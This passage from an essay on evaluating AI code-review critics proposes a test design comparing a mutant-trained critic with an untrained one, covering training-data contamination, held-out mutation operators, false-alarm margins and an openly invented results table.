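A score of 82% on 50 faults has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so chance can hardly explain the gap. Augment described its dataset as an expanded and corrected version of Greptile's. If the list of known faults grew, the same comments would cover a smaller share of it. Deciding what to count can evidently matter as much as choosing between injected and real faults, and companies decide what to count knowing which tool they want to win.

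### A design for comparing two critics

Suppose a team has trained critic A on mutants and wants to know whether it is better than critic B, which has had no such training. The team could start with 400 programming tasks and prepare four versions of the code for each:

- the reference program
- a mutant from an operator in A's training data
- a mutant from an operator that A has never trained on
- a real fault, such as a failed attempt by a code-writing model

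Each critic sees one version at a time and may make up to three claims. The same grading rule should apply to mutants and real faults, since otherwise a difference in the results may come from the grading. Requiring the critic to give an input on which the program fails would work for both, and a person could check a sample of the written explanations.

The tasks and solutions should be newer than either model's training data. This is especially important for tests with mutants, because a model that has memorised the reference program can notice the changed token without working out what the code does. Of Mahmud's 114 designs, 97 use reference code from a public benchmark that may be in the models' training data. The models scored higher on these than on newer designs, although the newer ones were also longer. If the team has to use old tasks, it should at least write new solutions to mutate.

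Keeping the test programs out of A's training data isn't enough, because A may have learned what its training operators usually do to code. Mutants from operators A hasn't trained on check for this. These operators should differ substantially from the training ones. If A has trained on changing `<` to `<=`, changing `>` to `>=` is hardly a new kind of fault.

The team can get mutants that the critics sometimes miss by running other models on a set of mutants first and keeping the difficult ones. It shouldn't use A or B for this, because choosing the mutants that A misses would make A look worse than it is.

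Measuring a critic's false-alarm rate takes more programs than measuring its detection rate. With 400 correct programs, a measured false-alarm rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. If one program in twenty is faulty and the critic detects 80% of faults, its precision could be about 24–38%. Adding 1,200 correct programs, with no need to create faulty versions of them, halves the margin and narrows the precision range to 27–33%.

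Evaluators should inspect the faults that critics missed before reporting results. Mahmud found that in six of an initial 120 pairs, the "buggy" design was logically correct and failed its test only because of how the simulator works. Those six pairs accounted for half of the missed bugs, 59 out of 118.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
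| Mutants from operators in A's training data | 92% | 80% |
| Mutants from other operators | 78% | 79% |
| Real faults | 55% | 58% |
| False alarms on correct programs | 12% | 8% |

A test on familiar mutants alone would have favoured A by 12 points. That lead disappears on other operators, so A has mostly learned to recognise particular edits. With only 400 programs, the difference on real faults is too small to show which critic is better, but the gap in false alarms across 1,600 programs is much larger than chance would explain. If one program in twenty has a real fault, about 19% of A's reports would be right, compared with 28% of B's, so the team should choose B.
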